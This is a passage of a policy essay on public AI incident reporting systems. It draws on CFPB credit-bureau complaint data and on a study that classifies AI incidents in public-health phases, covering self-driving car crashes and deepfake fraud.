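The CFPB's data show why this is risky. About 90% of people who complain about credit report errors say they had already disputed them with the credit bureau. From 2024 to mid-2025, Equifax confirmed the earlier dispute in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian usually confirmed one more often than consumers claimed it. Customers of the three bureaus are unlikely to differ that much, so some of the bureaus' records or answers must be unreliable.

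An AI reporting agency should therefore keep a contested report on file, marked as unconfirmed, and withhold it from the public until someone has checked it. Keeping the report is hard on an innocent company that cannot disprove the accusation. Withholding it also delays a true warning if the company's records are wrong.

### Losing staff, money and data

Complaint handling can get worse while published figures such as response times improve, so very fast answers can be a sign of trouble. TransUnion told a congressional inquiry that its staff for complaints and disputes fell from 255 in 2019 to 171 in 2021, and Equifax's fell from 1,300 to 1,040. Complaints were rising, yet by late 2020 the three major credit bureaus were closing most of them within a few days, before they could have finished investigating. The share of complaints that ended in relief fell from nearly 25% in 2019 to less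 than 2% in 2021.

An agency can also lose capacity for political reasons. National Mortgage News reports that Russell Vought, the CFPB's acting director, has cut enforcement and drastically reduced supervision of companies. Even so, of the complaints the CFPB sent to companies in 2025, 97% went out within a day. Much of this forwarding is automatic, so it can continue after the people who would act on patterns in the complaints have left. As at Action Fraud, an agency can go on accepting more reports than its investigators can handle.

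Averages can also hide a breakdown in one part of the system. Companies answered 99.6% of CFPB complaints on time in 2025, but missed the deadline for 31% of complaints about student loans.

Changing the definition of a backlog can make worsening delays harder to see. The CFPB now counts a complaint as part of its backlog only after 30 days and treats anything newer as routine work. This may help staff set priorities, but Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026) notes that the new definition could change public discussion of delays, since the backlog will look smaller even if nobody answers any faster.

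The law could require the agency running an AI reporting system to publish its typical waiting time, the number of analysts and the number of reports read by a person, using fixed definitions. Publishing these figures would reveal a loss of staff but could not reverse it. The law could also set a minimum budget, though that minimum might soon be too small if AI use kept growing.

A public AI reporting system could also lose an organisation that supplies reports, as Consumer Sentinel lost the National Center for Disaster Fraud. Consumer Sentinel, which the FTC runs, gained Visa and HSBC's American bank as contributors at the same time, so the total number of reports could rise and hide the missing ones. Analysts can avoid this by calculating trends only from organisations that contributed throughout, but that leaves out the newest contributors, which might be the first to see a new kind of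 harm.

A public AI reporting system may face more political opposition than a fraud complaint system, because few legislators would defend scammers. McGregor says that even the US product safety regulator's authority to publish hazard data is still contested.

### Misreading the numbers

Easier filing and press attention can raise the number of reported AI incidents, just as greater harm or wider use can. The FTC's new form raised online complaints by about a third. Complaints to the CFPB about checking and savings accounts spiked in early 2025 after the agency announced several enforcement cases.

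Weak evidence can also seem more authoritative as it spreads. The Guardian reported that fraud using deepfakes, or AI-made imitations of real people, was happening on an "industrial scale". It based the report on an informal post on the AI Incident Database's blog, which the headline called a "study".

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* recounts this episode and proposes a more careful way to make such statements. Health agencies often have to act before they know how many people are ill, so they declare which phase an outbreak has reached. The paper defines six phases for AI incidents.

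| Phase | What it means |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No known incidents, perhaps because nobody has noticed them |
| Rare occurrence | Occasional incidents, at a low rate for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents growing faster than use |
| Endemic, unmitigated | A persistently high rate |
| Endemic, mitigated | A lower rate and less severe harm |
| Rare, mitigated | Few and mild incidents because controls are working |

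The researchers used the AI Incident Database, which held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them in October 2025. Their method has four steps:

1. Correct for late reports. Incidents involving self-driving cars entered the record an average of 170 days after they happened.
2. Divide the number of incidents by a measure of use, such as miles driven.
3. Adjust for publicity where necessary, using Google search trends.
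4. Look for lasting changes in the level or direction of the result, and assign a phase to each month.

Experts then weigh the result against what they know about the technology and declare a phase.

California's compulsory crash reports let the researchers test the statistical part. They classified each month from January 2019 to February 2025 by phase twice, once using the AI Incident Database, which had 0 to 4 self-driving incidents a month, and once using the collisions that companies reported to the state, which ranged from 0 to 22 a month. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.123, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.062. The exact figures need some caution because the paper counts 85 months in a period that contains 74, but the agreement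 is clearly very poor.

The AI Incident Database listed no incidents in more than half of the months, although the state recorded at least one collision in every month. Journalists cover serious collisions, such as a car dragging a pedestrian, but seldom write about minor ones, such as a scraped bumper.

The measured fall in incidents per mile between 2020 and 2024 was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so it could easily have been due to chance.

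The researchers argue that people can still learn a lot by reading the reports. After setting aside Teslas, which had human supervision, they found three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, the start of Cruise's incidents in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. This is a modest success, because these are changes in which cars were on the road, as the researchers acknowledge, and do not show whether the cars became safer. The researchers also appear to have read the reports themselves, already knowing the industry's history, so a separate panel of experts might not reach the same conclusions.

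The researchers analysed 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They estimated use of deepfake tools from the number of people who had bookmarked eight open-source ones on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The adjusted level of incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months, while the raw count did not surge until 2023. No compulsory reports of deepfakes exist to check the adjusted result against.

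The result held when the researchers changed their model's settings, but every version used the same reports and the same rough measure of use. That measure, bookmarks, reflects programmers' interest rather than how many fake voices criminals make. Choosing the phase also required judgement. The six-phase rules gave "endemic, mitigated", but the researchers chose "endemic, unmitigated" because they knew of no intervention that had reduced the problem at a structural level.

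Voluntary reports can therefore establish that a harm exists, describe how it happens and suggest where to investigate, but they cannot give the rate of harm. Analysts who know the industry well may also be able to tell from the reports when a product arrived or disappeared.

A jump in reports just after a news story, a product launch or a change to the form should make readers wary. Agencies could ask a panel of experts to explain any change in the number of reports, but people could mistake the panel's educated guess for a measurement.

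Companies' counts of the problems they have fixed can be misleading. In July 2022, thousands of people sent the same complaint to all three credit bureaus on the same day. Equifax reported giving relief in 53 of 8,693 cases, but the wording of its replies suggested that it had changed something in 4,415. An AI agency that judges itself by the number of corrections would need to check a sample of them. Checking takes skill as well as time, because a chatbot that answers an inspector correctly may still give the next customer a wrong answer.

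### A complaint channel instead of regulation

A government can point to a complaint form as proof that it is dealing with a problem. Running the form costs less than inspecting companies and offends fewer of them. But the government can answer every person who complains without fixing the problem behind the complaints.

Credit reporting looks like an example. Its share of complaints to the CFPB rose from 75% in 2022 to 79% in 2023, 85% in 2024 and 88% in 2025. Companies closed about 90% of all complaints in 2025 with an explanation or a non-monetary change, and less than 1% with a payment. If consumer groups are right about the errors, millions of individual corrections have not fixed the process that causes the errors. If the industry is right about credit repair firms, the complaint system has become part of the problem. Forwarding complaints more efficiently would not be enough in either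 case.

The warning sign that an AI reporting system was failing would be the same fault recurring after companies had closed earlier reports about it. The law could require a regulator to investigate a fault, or explain publicly why it will not, once a certain number of people have reported it. But organised groups could try to reach a fixed number with false reports, so the regulator would have to verify reports before counting them.

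Others prefer a weak channel to none. EPIC (2025), an American privacy group, argues that the CFPB's process may be the only recourse some consumers have in a financial dispute. The AI Incident Database has no power over companies, but McGregor says it helped lay the foundations for the OECD's common reporting framework, which led the standards bodies ETSI and ISO to begin work on AI incidents.

The credit bureaus' discarded complaints are the strongest support for this view. The CFPB could expose the faulty screening because it had kept both the complaints and the companies' replies. Without that record, each person who received a form letter would have known only about their own letter.
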